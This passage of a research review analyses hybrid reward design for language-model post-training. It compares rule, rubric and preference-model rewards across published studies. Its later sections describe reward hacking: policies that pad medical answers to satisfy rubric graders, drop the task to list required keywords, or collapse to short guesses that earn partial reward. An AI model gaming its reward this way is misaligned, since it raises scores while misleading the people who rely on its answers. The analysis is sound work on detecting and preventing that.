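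The most negative results come from prompted judges, which have not been trained on rubric-conditioned preferences. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) prompted Qwen2.5-7B to judge whether medical answers met a criterion, then repeated the test with the criterion reversed. The verdict changed in 16.8% of cases for answers from one model and 32.2% for answers from another. They count every unchanged verdict as a failure, which is too strict, because an answer that never mentions a drug meets neither "recommends the drug" nor "advises against the drug". The judge also did poorly when the criterion stayed the same and the answer changed. When one answer was written to meet the criterion and another to break it, the verdicts differed as expected in only 37.7% of pairs. Results from a small, fairly old judge that often misses such differences can't establish that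 trained models ignore their criteria, but a designer who relies on such a judge would have little control over its verdicts.

Stronger judges have the subtler problem that their scores depend partly on how the scale is numbered. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, kept the criteria but reversed the numbering, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor. If a judge follows the descriptions, its reversed scores, once converted back, should match its normal scores as often as two scorings on the normal scale match each other. Across seven judges and five benchmarks, agreement was lower in 34 of 35 combinations, and by more than two points in 30. On a summary benchmark, Gemma-4-31B repeated its own score 97.7% of the time on the normal scale but matched it only 80.8% of the time after the reversal. For GPT-5.4 the figures were 86.2% and 81.9%. Averaging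 the scores from both scales reduces the dependence on either one but requires a second pass. NVIDIA's yes-or-no format avoids numbered scales, though a model could have a similar bias towards "yes".

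## Do hybrid rewards beat either component alone?

A fair test needs at least three training runs: one on the rule score alone, one on the preference score alone, and one on both. All three should start from the same policy and use the same prompts and training budget. Few studies include all three. Most start with one kind of reward, add the other and report an improvement. That shows the addition helped, but the added reward might have done just as well alone.

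Training on one component alone tends to give the best results on that component's own measure, so a hybrid can be the better choice overall without winning on either. In the blue-sky example, training on the preference score produces answers like A, and training on the word limit produces a mixture of B and C. A hybrid policy that usually writes B and occasionally writes A will break the limit more often than the rule-trained policy, and raters may like its answers a little less than those of the preference-trained one. Most users would still choose the hybrid. But a designer can also get a policy between the two extremes by training on the rule alone and stopping early, or by raising the penalty for drifting from the starting model. A hybrid is worth using only if its answers are better than the ones these simpler methods give at the same level of compliance.

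Researchers should tune the single-reward runs as carefully as the hybrid's weights. They should also keep the amount of grading similar. A rubric with ten items can take ten grader calls per answer, while a preference model takes one short pass, so a hybrid may win because it uses more computation for grading. Results for HERO, the banded reward for mathematics, show how much grading can matter. After training on a mixture of problems, the model trained with HERO scored 64.1 on hard-to-check tests, compared with 58.9 for the model trained with HERO's rule-based checker alone. In an appendix, Tao and colleagues replaced that checker with a 7-billion-parameter language model that judged correctness. Training with this single reward raised the score to 63.3, which recovered most of the hybrid's advantage without combining rewards.

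The evaluator should also have played no part in training, a condition that Mu and colleagues' ablations didn't meet.

### Rules extracted from the preference data

*AutoRule* tests whether rules add anything to a preference model when both come from the same kind of comparison. It drew its rules from 256 random pairs in UltraFeedback, a dataset in which language models supplied the preferences. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, read each labeled pair and reasoned step by step about why the preferred answer was better. It then listed the rules implicit in each chain of reasoning and merged duplicates across all the lists, which typically cut the set to 1–2% of its original size. One of the remaining rules is to avoid assumptions when a request is ambiguous and to ask for clarification.

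During training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct checked every answer against every rule, and the rule score was the fraction of rules the answer passed. The researchers told the model to pass a rule only if the answer was also concise. The paper's general formula has no balancing weight, but for the main experiments the researchers multiplied the fraction by 10 and subtracted 7.5. The subtraction doesn't affect the advantages, so the rules effectively had a weight of 10.

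The table compares policies trained from Llama-3-8B. The first column shows the win rate against the supervised model that reinforcement learning started from. The other columns come from AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge compares each answer with GPT-4 Turbo's, and the length-controlled figure corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers.

| Training reward | Win rate on UltraFeedback | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, uncorrected |
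|---|---|---|---|
| Preference model | 75.9% | 15.1% | 16.1% |
| Preference model, length penalty | 76.1% | 16.2% | 12.5% |
| Preference model, settings tuned for length | 75.9% | 16.8% | 16.8% |
| Preference model plus rules | 77.2% | 21.6% | 18.6% |
| The same, without scaling or conciseness | 75.7% | 14.5% | 17.8% |
| The same, without one of the two | 74.6% | 16.5% | 21.6% |

The paper's headline improvement of 28.6% is the relative gain from 16.8% to 21.6%. That is a large difference, but the last two rows make its cause uncertain. Without the scaling and the conciseness instruction, the hybrid did slightly worse than the preference model alone on the length-controlled measure. (The labels in the paper's ablation table need correcting. Its two AlpacaEval headings are the reverse of those in the main results. For the last row, the table's label indicates that only the conciseness instruction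 is missing, whereas the text describes a run that lacks only the scaling. On either reading, most of the gain disappears.)

The scaling probably mattered because GRPO sampled only two answers per prompt in these runs. With two answers, the advantages are equal and opposite however far apart the rewards are, so the rules affect training only when they change which answer scores higher. An unscaled rule score would seldom do that. Suppose one answer leads by 1 preference point and the other passes 20 percentage points more of the rules. With a weight of 10, the second answer gains 2 points on the first and overtakes it, but with a weight of 1 it gains only 0.2 and stays behind.

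The conciseness instruction is a bigger problem for the comparison. It applies to every rule, so a wordy answer can fail them all and lose up to 10 points, while the length-penalty baseline subtracts only half a point for every 300 tokens. A fairer control would replace the rules with a single question, whether the answer is concise, and give it a weight of 10. If that run also reached 21.6%, the extracted rules would have contributed nothing. The uncorrected win rate also rose, from 16.1% to 18.6%, which is some evidence that the rules did contribute, because that measure tends to be lower for short answers.

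The researchers also trained AutoRule and three of the baselines for two full passes over the data to see whether performance fell during training. After step 52, the UltraFeedback win rate declined for the plain preference-model run and the one with a length penalty. It held steady for AutoRule and for the preference-model run with settings tuned for length, which used a larger drift penalty and a lower learning rate. On AlpacaEval, AutoRule finished about 5 points ahead of the tuned run. Each checkpoint was scored on only 128 prompts, so a single score has a standard error of three or four points, though AutoRule led throughout training. The more cautious settings were enough to prevent the decline on UltraFeedback, and the rules seem to have helped mainly on AlpacaEval.

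Results on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations, were mixed. For this test, the researchers extracted separate rules from human judgments on half of the benchmark's 80 questions and evaluated on the rest. The hybrid scored higher than the preference model alone on the second turn (7.83 vs. 7.38) but lower on the first (7.88 vs. 7.98).

AutoRule's main experiments don't include a policy trained on the rules alone. A rules-only run would have been especially informative because the rules come from the same kind of data as the preference model. It could have shown whether a few readable sentences can replace the learned score or only correct it.

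### A rubric, a holistic judge and code checks

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* does include a rules-only run, but its hybrid has a prompted judge in place of a trained preference model. Before training, GPT-5 writes a weighted rubric for each prompt. Another model extracts requirements that code can check, such as a word limit, and writes the code. During training, a grader marks each rubric item as met, partly met or not met, which gives the rubric score $s_r$. The same model separately rates the whole answer from 0 to 10, and dividing by 10 gives the holistic score $s_g$. If there are code checks, $s_c$ is the fraction that pass, and the reward is

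$$R=\frac{s_r+s_c+\alpha s_g}{2+\alpha}.$$

Without code checks, the reward is $(s_r+\alpha s_g)/(1+\alpha)$. Suppose the word limit in the blue-sky prompt is the only code check, and A breaks it but gets 0.9 for both its rubric and holistic scores. With $\alpha=1$, A's reward is 0.6, a third of a point lower than if it had met the limit. With $\alpha=0$, its reward is 0.45, which is half a point lower.

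On RewardBench 2, before any training, the researchers compared the parts of the reward with two different models as the judge.

| Parts of the reward | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as judge | Qwen3-30B-A3B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Holistic score | 80.0 | 66.3 |
| Rubric | 77.0 | 72.2 |
| Rubric and holistic score | 84.7 | 76.5 |
| Rubric, holistic score and code checks | 85.1 | 78.1 |

With either judge, combining the two scores did at least four points better than using the better one alone, even though the weaker judge did better with the rubric than without it and the stronger judge did worse. Some of the gain may come from averaging two noisy judgments, which usually helps even if both measure the same thing. The ablation has no run that averages several holistic scores, so it can't separate this effect from the benefit of using two kinds of score.

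Adding the holistic score and the code checks also made the reward less dependent on good rubrics. When an open-weight Qwen model wrote the rubrics instead of GPT-5, the rubric-only score fell from 77.0 to 75.0, but the full hybrid's score fell only from 85.1 to 84.5.

Skywork-Reward-V2, a trained preference model with 8 billion parameters, scored 84.1 on the same benchmark by itself. On RM-Bench, a similar test, it scored 92.8 and the hybrid scored 91.1. So the hybrid made a prompted judge about as accurate as a good preference model, but it needed many more grader calls. The experiments didn't test whether it would improve a good preference model.

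The researchers then trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on several of these rewards, with the same prompts, optimizer settings and budget each time. IFBench, like IFEval, tests whether a model follows requirements that code can check. GPT-4.1, which had no role in the reward, scored the WritingBench responses.

| Training reward | IFEval | IFBench | WritingBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
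| None | 57.1 | 13.4 | 50.4 | 40.3 |
| Skywork preference model | 56.1 | 17.9 | 58.7 | 44.2 |
| Rubric | 64.7 | 18.9 | 57.9 | 47.2 |
| Rubric and holistic score | 65.7 | 19.3 | 58.4 | 47.8 |
| Rubric, holistic score and code checks | 69.2 | 21.3 | 59.3 | 49.9 |

The holistic score added only 0.6 points to the rubric's average, which is hard to tell from noise when individual scores vary by up to a point between runs. By itself, the holistic score raised IFEval to 64.6 but WritingBench only to 53.2, so most of the gain in writing seems to have come from the rubric. The advantage of combining the two was therefore much smaller in training than on RewardBench 2. One possible reason is that $\alpha$ fell steadily from 1 to 0 over the first 800 steps, roughly the length of the run, so the holistic score had no influence by the end. The researchers chose this schedule because they expected answers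 to the same prompt to become similar in overall quality during training, but they didn't compare it with a constant weight.

Code checks added another 2.1 points, mostly through a 3.5-point gain on IFEval. A separate analysis suggests why. It used 100 prompts on which some sampled answers met more of the coded requirements than others, and scored the same answers ten times. With code checks, the answer with the highest reward met every requirement in 69.5% of cases, compared with 48.0% without them. An answer's advantage also changed sign less often from one scoring to the next, in 11.8% of cases instead of 18.6%. IFEval measures the same kind of requirement, so a gain there was likely.

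The Skywork preference model alone did better on WritingBench than the rubric alone, and slightly better than the rubric with the holistic score, but it lowered IFEval by a point. A hybrid is supposed to exploit such complementary strengths, so combining the Skywork score with the rubric or the code checks would come much closer to a test of hybrids, but no run did this. The Skywork baseline may also have been at a disadvantage. The researchers multiplied each answer's distance from the mean reward by 6 instead of dividing it by the standard deviation, a setting that suits rewards between 0 and 1. If Skywork's much wider-ranging scores entered the formula unscaled, the updates would have been far larger than in the other runs.

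### Adding a quality score to automatic checks

Other researchers started with automatic checks and added a judgment of quality. In an early test, *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an open training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, compared a reward for correct answers with the same reward plus a reward model's score. The correctness reward alone performed better on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and adding the scores made the results noisier.

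This is a reasonable warning for tasks with definite answers, where the check already measures what the developer wants and a preference score can mostly just distract from it. But it has little bearing on essays or advice. The policy had also already gone through preference training with DPO, so the experiment tested only whether to keep using preferences at this stage.

In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) found a case where checks alone were clearly not enough. They trained a Tulu model on prompts with up to five coded constraints, such as required keywords or a minimum length. The policy became very good at meeting the constraints but sometimes stopped doing the task. Given a word problem about flower prices and a list of required keywords, one policy repeated the keywords in bold and never attempted the mathematics.

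As a remedy, they added a general preference model, with this rule for an answer whose check score is $V$ and whose preference score is $S$:

$$F=\begin{cases}V+1 & \text{if } V>0 \text{ and } S>7,\\ V-0.5 & \text{if } V>0 \text{ and } S\le 7,\\ V & \text{if } V\le 0.\end{cases}$$

They chose 7 because it was about the preference model's average score. For the blue-sky answers, a threshold at their average of 2 would give B a reward of 2, C 0.5, and A and D 0, so B would come first. With several constraints, a high preference score can more easily make up for a missed constraint. If each constraint is worth one point, an answer above the threshold that meets two constraints gets 3, while one below it that meets three gets 2.5.

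| Policy | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Checks alone | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Checks and preference model | 86.1 | 30.0 | 31.6 |

The hybrid kept most of the chat quality that training on checks alone had destroyed, but it lost about three-quarters of that training's gain on IFBench, whose constraints don't appear in training. *IFDECORATOR* (2025) argues that mixing the rewards in this way only trades one ability against the other, which fits these figures. Pyatkin and colleagues tried only one threshold and one bonus size, so a better trade may exist. They report no run trained on the preference model alone. They report the hybrid after 1,100 steps, but their runs typically lasted about 2,000, so shorter training may explain some of the difference.

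*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) tested the alternative of simply holding the policy closer to its starting point. Across five model set-ups, training on coded constraints alone raised compliance on IFBench from 27.0% to 44.9% but lowered answer quality, as rated by GPT-5.6 Sol, from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. For the smallest model, increasing the drift penalty returned quality to its original level, but it did so by preventing nearly all of the learning: compliance ended only 0.8 points above where it had started.

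The paper's own method, CALIF, did better without using a judge or preference model. It estimates the probability that the starting model assigns to an answer, given the request without the constraints. Training on checks alone had made the smallest model's answers much less probable by this measure. CALIF adds a bonus of 0.1 if the probability lies between those of the starting model's usual answers with and without the constraints. Answers above the upper limit get no reward at all, because an early version that rewarded probability without a limit taught the policy to repeat phrases. For the smallest model, CALIF raised compliance by 6.6 points with quality unchanged. Averaged over the five set-ups, compliance rose to 34.6% and quality to 4.59.

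Yoon and colleagues also tested a hybrid in which a prompted judge awards the 0.1 bonus to answers that score above its average. They ran it on two of the models, with nine measures from three benchmarks whose rubrics cover both constraints and content. The version with the larger judge beat training on checks alone in 14 of the 18 comparisons, but it beat the untrained models in only 8. Adding the judge mostly repaired damage that the checks had caused. CALIF also did better than either judge on most measures, which suggests that a quality score helps partly by keeping the model answering the question, and that a signal that takes less compute can do the same.

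### Criteria alone against preference models

In some comparisons, written criteria alone did better than preference models. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), the best-known example, generated a checklist for each of 130,000 real user instructions by having a language model look at answers of varying quality and list the ways they could fail. Each item's score was the average of 25 scores from a 72-billion-parameter judge, together with a code check where one applied. The researchers labelled the better answer in each pair by its weighted checklist score and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on those labels with DPO. In the baselines, the labels came from two trained preference models or from the same judge without a checklist.

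| Source of labels | FollowBench, all constraints met | Arena-Hard, style-controlled | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 71.4 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| Skywork preference model | 69.5 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM preference model | 70.4 | 46.4 | 38.1 |
| Judge without checklist | 70.3 | 44.4 | 33.4 |
| Checklist | 75.3 | 48.4 | 37.1 |

The title overstates these results. The checklist was the only source of labels that improved scores on every benchmark, and it was clearly best on FollowBench, which measures how many stated constraints an answer satisfies. But the Skywork model did better on the two general chat tests, by more than four points on AlpacaEval, so someone training a general assistant could reasonably prefer it.

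The run with the judge but no checklist is a useful control because it used the same 72-billion-parameter model with the same 25 samples. It did worse than the checklist on all three tests, so the size of the judge can't explain the gains. The comparison with the preference models is less even, because grading the 130,000 pairs took roughly four days on eight H100 processors, far more compute than a preference model would need.

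The researchers added one general criterion to every checklist because, in early experiments, policies optimized for the checklists sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer. This criterion measures whether the response addresses the request directly and suits its context, and it carries the maximum weight. It is close to a holistic judgment, so even this criteria-only method includes some of what a preference model would supply. The researchers suggest combining checklists with trainable judges in future work but don't test it.

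*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang et al., 2025) compared three ways of using a prompted judge, GPT-4o-mini, as the reward for medical and scientific questions. The judge either (1) rated the whole answer from 1 to 10, (2) checked each rubric item separately, with the results combined in a weighted sum, or (3) read the rubric and then gave one overall rating. The third method resembles the conditioned preference models of the previous section, though this judge had no preference training. It gave the best results overall, with relative gains over the first method of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

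The HealthBench gain is the less certain of the two, because GPT-4o-mini also graded the finished policies. Much of the gain also appears to come from the reference answers that the rubric writer could see. In a separate experiment on 1,000 held-out HealthBench prompts, the policy trained on plain ratings scored 23.9%. Showing the judge a reference answer without a rubric raised the score to 31.7%, and using a rubric written without the reference raised it to 32.0%. A rubric written with the reference reached 35.9%, about four points more than showing the judge the reference alone.

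### What developers report doing

Published training recipes combine rules and preferences more often than research papers test the combination, but they mostly do so by routing each prompt to one kind of reward or by training on preferences first and rules later. Tulu 3, for example, used DPO on preference pairs before reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. At 8 billion parameters, the second stage raised GSM8K from 84.3 to 87.6, IFEval from 81.1 to 82.4, and AlpacaEval by a point. A rules-only stage evidently does not always cause the severe loss of chat quality that Pyatkin and colleagues saw when they trained on constraints alone and pushed IFEval about ten points higher.

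*STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) describes training a model that handles images and text, with rewards routed by type of task. Tasks with a known answer are checked for correctness, including with geometric measures for locating objects in a picture. Open-ended tasks go to a preference model that reasons about pairs of answers before scoring them, and other models add penalties to discourage unsafe or unreliable behaviour. An open-ended answer can therefore receive a hybrid reward, the sum of a preference score and a deduction for breaking a rule, as in Sparrow or OpenAI's rule-based rewards.

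Other developers have relied more heavily on rules. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1 with rule-based rewards for accuracy and format, which *AutoRule* describes as a way to limit the exploitation of learned rewards. Shan and Shao found rubric-like criteria in the reports on DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5, which shows that written criteria have since spread to open-ended tasks. However, a developer's choice of reward is weak evidence of the reward's merits, because cost, existing data and engineering convenience also influence the choice.

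Experiments on routing have mixed results. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) combined mathematics and open-ended instructions in each training step, scoring the first with a correctness check and the second with a reward model, and compared this with training on either kind of reward alone. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) also tried the simpler option of scoring everything with one preference model. When chat prompts replaced half of the mathematics prompts, this kept the gains in mathematics and added most of the gains in open-ended conversation. Using a verifier for the checkable half did less well on open-ended benchmarks when those prompts were questions from the web. A good preference model may therefore be enough for some mixtures of tasks, even where a correctness check is available. But those runs used Skywork-Reward-V2, which is unusually accurate,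 and a weaker preference model might not do so well.

### Which comparisons exist

The table lists the main studies in which researchers trained policies on rules, on an overall quality score, or on both for the same answer. Only RLMR, the creative-writing method of Liao and colleagues, combines a trained general preference model with written requirements and also has a full training run on each part alone. Its win rate depended on how the two parts were combined. An equal average did worse than the preference model alone, while the penalty that adjusts to each group did better than either part.

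| Study | Source of the quality score | Rules alone | Quality score alone | Both together | Result of combining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | Trained preference model | Yes | Yes | Average; adjusted penalty | Adjusted penalty beat both parts on three of four measures |
| Mu and colleagues | Trained preference model | On safety prompts only | Yes | Sum | Slightly better than rules alone, within noise |
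| *AutoRule* | Trained preference model | No | Yes | Sum | Better, but only with scaling and a conciseness instruction |
| Pyatkin and colleagues | Trained preference model | Yes | No | Bonus above a threshold | Better chat, weaker compliance than checks alone |
| *Tulu 3* | Trained reward model | Yes | No | Sum | Worse on grade-school mathematics |
| Tao and colleagues | Reward model for mathematics | Answer checker | Yes | Sum; bands | Bands beat both parts; sums gained little |
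| *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* | Prompted judge | Yes | Yes | Weighted average | 0.6 points above the rubric alone; code checks added 2.1 |
| Yoon and colleagues | Prompted judge | Yes | No | Bonus above a threshold | Better than checks alone on 14 of 18 measures |
| Gunjal and colleagues | Prompted judge | Yes | Yes | Judge reads the rubric | Best of the three overall |
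| *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* | Trained preference models | Yes | Yes | No | Not tested |

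## Does combining rewards make them harder to exploit?

A policy exploits, or "hacks", a reward when its score rises but its answers don't improve in the way the designer wanted. Hybrids seem to offer protection because an answer that exploits a flaw in either the preference model or the grader that applies the rules still has to score well on the other. If two judges each wrongly approve 10% of bad answers and their mistakes are independent, both will approve only 1% of bad answers.

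This argument assumes that the judges make different mistakes. If they make exactly the same ones, 10% of bad answers still fool both, and 5.5% do if their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5. The argument also assumes that an answer earns nothing for fooling only one judge, but if the scores are added, it still gets that judge's points. With independent mistakes, 19% of bad answers fool at least one judge, so adding a second judge nearly doubles the share of bad answers that earn undeserved reward.

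Even 1% may be too many, because training makes high-scoring answers more common. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces over-optimization to errors among the highest-scoring answers. Preference models and rubrics can both misjudge those answers, so two judges could make quite different mistakes on ordinary answers and still make the same mistakes on the highest-scoring ones. Zhang and colleagues also found that rubric-based rewards substantially reduced over-optimization, which is some support for adding rules to a preference model. The two-pass test in *AutoRule* gave similar support, though more cautious training settings also prevented the decline on one of its two measures.

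### When judges with and without the rubric disagree

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied a rubric used without a preference score. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). They then evaluated the results with three more capable models that were not used in training: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

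Some of the exploitation came from grading errors. At each checkpoint, the team took the criteria that the training grader newly marked as met and measured what share, by weight, all three evaluators rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions with the weak grader, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors, but both graders made the same kinds of errors in nearly the same proportions. They accepted answers that met only part of a requirement, credited claims that the answer only implied, or accepted answers that matched the topic but not the exact point. This suggests that a second language model checking the same criteria would make errors that are not very independent of the first's, though it doesn't prove that both graders made errors on the same answers.

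Using a stronger grader didn't fully solve the problem. After training with it on medical questions, the three evaluator models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. Their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what changed.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
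| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. Less than 9% rewarded an answer for being correct or for leaving something out. The policy's answers nearly tripled in length during training and contained more false claims.

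These results support adding a holistic score, because the overall rating fell as the rubric score rose. If the reward had included that rating, padding an answer with more items would have earned less reward. The two kinds of judgment also had different errors, which is necessary for the two-judges argument to hold.

But Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train a policy with a holistic score, and there are reasons to doubt that one would have fixed the problem. The evaluators didn't have the rubric, but their prompt told them to rate conciseness and relevance, count false claims, and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. Those instructions amount to a general rubric with the penalties that the training rubric mostly lacked, so the results support adding such penalties to the rubric just as much as they support adding a preference model. A trained preference model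 that favours long answers would have encouraged the padding. The evaluators' ratings also never served as a reward, so training didn't push the policy towards answers that fooled them.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found the same reversal in medicine, but its science results depended heavily on the judge. Two judges, neither of which saw a rubric, compared the untrained model's science answers with those of the model trained on summed rubric scores. GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's answers in 90.3% of comparisons, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred them in only 1.2%. A holistic score from GPT-5.6-luna would therefore have opposed what the policy was learning, while one from DeepSeek-V4-Pro would have reinforced it.

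The same paper includes a run that comes closer to the missing experiment. A judge read the whole medical checklist and gave one overall score, instead of separate verdicts to be added up. Policies trained on the summed verdicts scored 26.0 for appropriateness, while those trained on the single score reached 36.7 with no loss of rubric coverage. The untrained model scored 54.1, so using the single score avoided nearly 40% of the drop. Grading the answer as a whole evidently helps, but this judge still worked from the checklist, so the run doesn't test an independent preference score.

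### Why a sum can drift towards the easier reward

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when satisfying only one of several rewards still raises an answer's score. This can cause trouble even when each reward is reasonable. In the paper's main example, one reward is for solving a mathematics problem and the other is for keeping the answer short. Some short answers are correct, but it is much easier to write a short answer than a correct one.

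They reduce the problem to a policy that chooses among three kinds of response. A quick guess is always short and is correct with probability $\eta$. A worked solution is short and correct with probability $\eta$; otherwise it is too long, and correct with probability $\rho$. A useless response earns neither reward. With $\eta=0.1$, $\rho=0.9$ and one point for each reward, the outcomes are as follows.

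| Response | Both rewards | Brevity only | Correctness only | Neither | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick guess | 10% | 90% | 0% | 0% | 1.10 |
| Worked solution | 10% | 0% | 81% | 9% | 1.01 |
| Useless response | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 |

The worked solution is correct 91% of the time and the guess only 10%, yet the guess has the higher average total reward because it always receives some reward.

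The theorem covers any symmetric rule, meaning one that treats the two rewards as interchangeable, as long as a response scores higher for earning one reward than for earning neither, and at least as high for earning both as for earning one. If $\eta$ and $\rho$ are both below 1, GRPO's average update eventually leads the policy to write only quick guesses from any starting point, even one where nearly all of its responses are worked solutions.

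The proof compares the rewards that the two strategies earn. Both strategies earn both rewards 10% of the time, so neither gains an edge in those cases. In the other 90%, the guess always earns one reward, while the worked solution earns one reward nine times out of ten and otherwise earns nothing. The guess therefore never earns less and sometimes earns more. Since a higher reward never lowers an answer's advantage under GRPO, guesses have the higher average advantage regardless of the other answers in the group.

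This lead has little effect at first, because a strategy's update also depends on how often the policy already uses it. In one calculation, the policy starts with 45% worked solutions, 5% guesses and 50% useless responses. Worked solutions initially become more common because they are already frequent and score higher than the useless responses, so a developer who stopped training early would see only the improvement. As the useless responses disappear, guesses begin to displace the worked solutions, and they make up more than 99% of responses after 10,235 updates.

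Whether this outcome counts as hacking depends on what the designer wants. If the designer values brevity and correctness equally, the guess is better, scoring 1.10 to the worked solution's 1.01. If correctness deserves 90% of the weight and brevity 10%, the guess scores 0.19 and the worked solution 0.83, so training has favored the worse response.

### Why a smaller weight may not help

The obvious response, giving brevity a small weight, also takes the reward outside the theorem, but under GRPO the weight can cancel out. Suppose the policy writes eight answers to a hard problem, all of them wrong and two of them short. The short answers earn the brevity weight $w$ and the others earn 0. The group's mean and standard deviation are both proportional to $w$, so the short answers get an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58, whether $w$ is 1 or 0.001. In any group with only two reward levels,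 the size of the gap between them cancels in the same way.

A correct answer in the group changes this. If one of the six long answers is right, and the weights are 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for brevity, the correct answer gets an advantage of +2.62 and the short wrong ones get −0.13. The low weight on brevity works as intended on problems the policy can sometimes solve, but on problems it can't solve, it doesn't reduce how strongly training rewards short guesses.

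Li and colleagues calculated how small the brevity weight must be when no answer can earn both rewards. With a weight of 1 on correctness, and worked solutions that succeed 70% of the time, any brevity weight below 0.88 is safe. At a 50% success rate, the limit is 0.52 if the policy starts with mostly worked solutions and 0.29 if it starts with mostly guesses. At 30%, the limit is 0.21 for the first starting policy and effectively zero for the second, since guesses won even with a weight of 0.001. A real training set mixes easy and hard problems, so a single weight can't suit them all.

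These limits depend heavily on dividing by the standard deviation. Without that division, any brevity weight below the success rate is safe in the same model, so at a 30% success rate a weight of 0.2 would work from either starting point. Li and colleagues trained without the division only with equal weights, so their experiments don't rule out the simple alternative of dropping the division and using a small weight.

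### Crediting the second reward only when the answer earns the first

Their own remedy, trust-anchored gating (TAG), picks one reward as the anchor and counts the other only if the answer earns the anchor. For an anchor $P$ and a secondary reward $A$, each 0 or 1, the training reward is

$$R = P\cdot\frac{1+\lambda A}{1+\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda=1$, a wrong answer gets 0 however short it is, a long correct answer gets 0.5, and a short correct answer gets 1. The eight wrong answers in the example now tie, so that problem contributes nothing to the update. A second theorem shows that if correctness is the anchor and worked solutions sometimes succeed, the policy converges to worked solutions from any starting point, for any positive $\lambda$. A short wrong answer always gets the lowest possible reward, so its advantage can never be positive.

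To choose the anchor, the method trains a copy of the starting model on each reward alone for 300 steps, then measures how far each copy has moved, using the average log-ratio per token on the copy's own answers. The reward that moved its copy least becomes the anchor. The reasoning is that the starting model almost never takes shortcuts, such as answering every problem with the same number, so a copy that learns one moves a long way. Qwen3-4B moved 1.01 when trained on correctness and 4.18 when trained on brevity. Correctness became the anchor in every setting the team tested.

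But low drift is a doubtful measure of trustworthiness. If every answer already satisfies a rule, all the advantages are zero and the copy doesn't change, so that rule would become the anchor even if it were trivial. Li and colleagues acknowledge that low drift doesn't guarantee agreement with what the designer wants. Most designers know which requirement comes first and could make it the anchor without a trial.

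### What happened in training

The main experiments used two secondary rewards for mathematics. One gave a point for an answer under 200 tokens. The other, which was deliberately flawed, gave a point whenever the final answer was negative, although only about 5% of the correct answers are negative. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B, where pass@4 is the chance that at least one of four attempts at a problem is correct.

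| Training reward | pass@4 with brevity reward | Average tokens | pass@4 with negative-answer reward | Negative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.076 | 497 | 0.076 | 0.5% |
| Correctness alone | 0.634 | 310 | 0.634 | 3.9% |
| Equal sum | 0.220 | 9 | 0.041 | 100% |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.213 | 9 | 0.616 | 4.1% |
| Lower of the two scores | 0.219 | 9 | 0.051 | 76.1% |
| Constrained, with multiplier | 0.222 | 9 | 0.040 | 91.9% |
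| MO-GRPO | 0.217 | 9 | 0.021 | 100% |
| TAG | 0.581 | 175 | 0.632 | 4.1% |

With the brevity reward, every combination except TAG produced a policy that wrote only a nine-token guess. TAG scored 0.581, against 0.220 for the sum, and the policy trained with it gave answers 44% shorter than those of the policy trained on correctness alone. With the negative-answer reward, a small weight prevented the collapse at this model size, but on the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, every weight from 0.1 to 0.5 produced a policy whose answers were nearly all negative.

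The constrained version aimed for at least half of the answers to be short. It started with a multiplier of 0.5 on the brevity reward and lowered it once the policy met the target. The multiplier reached zero within about twenty steps. The policy then trained on correctness alone but never recovered. Lowering the multiplier probably came too late, because the policy had already almost stopped writing worked solutions and the correctness reward therefore had few to reinforce.

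MO-GRPO, which normalizes each reward separately, also failed in the experiments, doing no better than the plain sum. The theorem doesn't cover this method, and in the simplified model it can keep worked solutions if enough answers earn both rewards. With $\rho=0.9$ and groups of eight, worked solutions become stable once $\eta$ exceeds about 0.18.

Of the failures, taking the lower of the two scores is the most informative about the two-judges argument. For pass-or-fail rewards, this is the same as multiplying them, so an answer that satisfies only one earns nothing. The policy still collapsed with the brevity reward, because a short guess is sometimes correct and earns the reward, while a correct answer over the length limit never does. To avoid this, a reward has to give some credit for correctness alone but none for brevity alone. TAG does this by giving a long correct answer 0.5.

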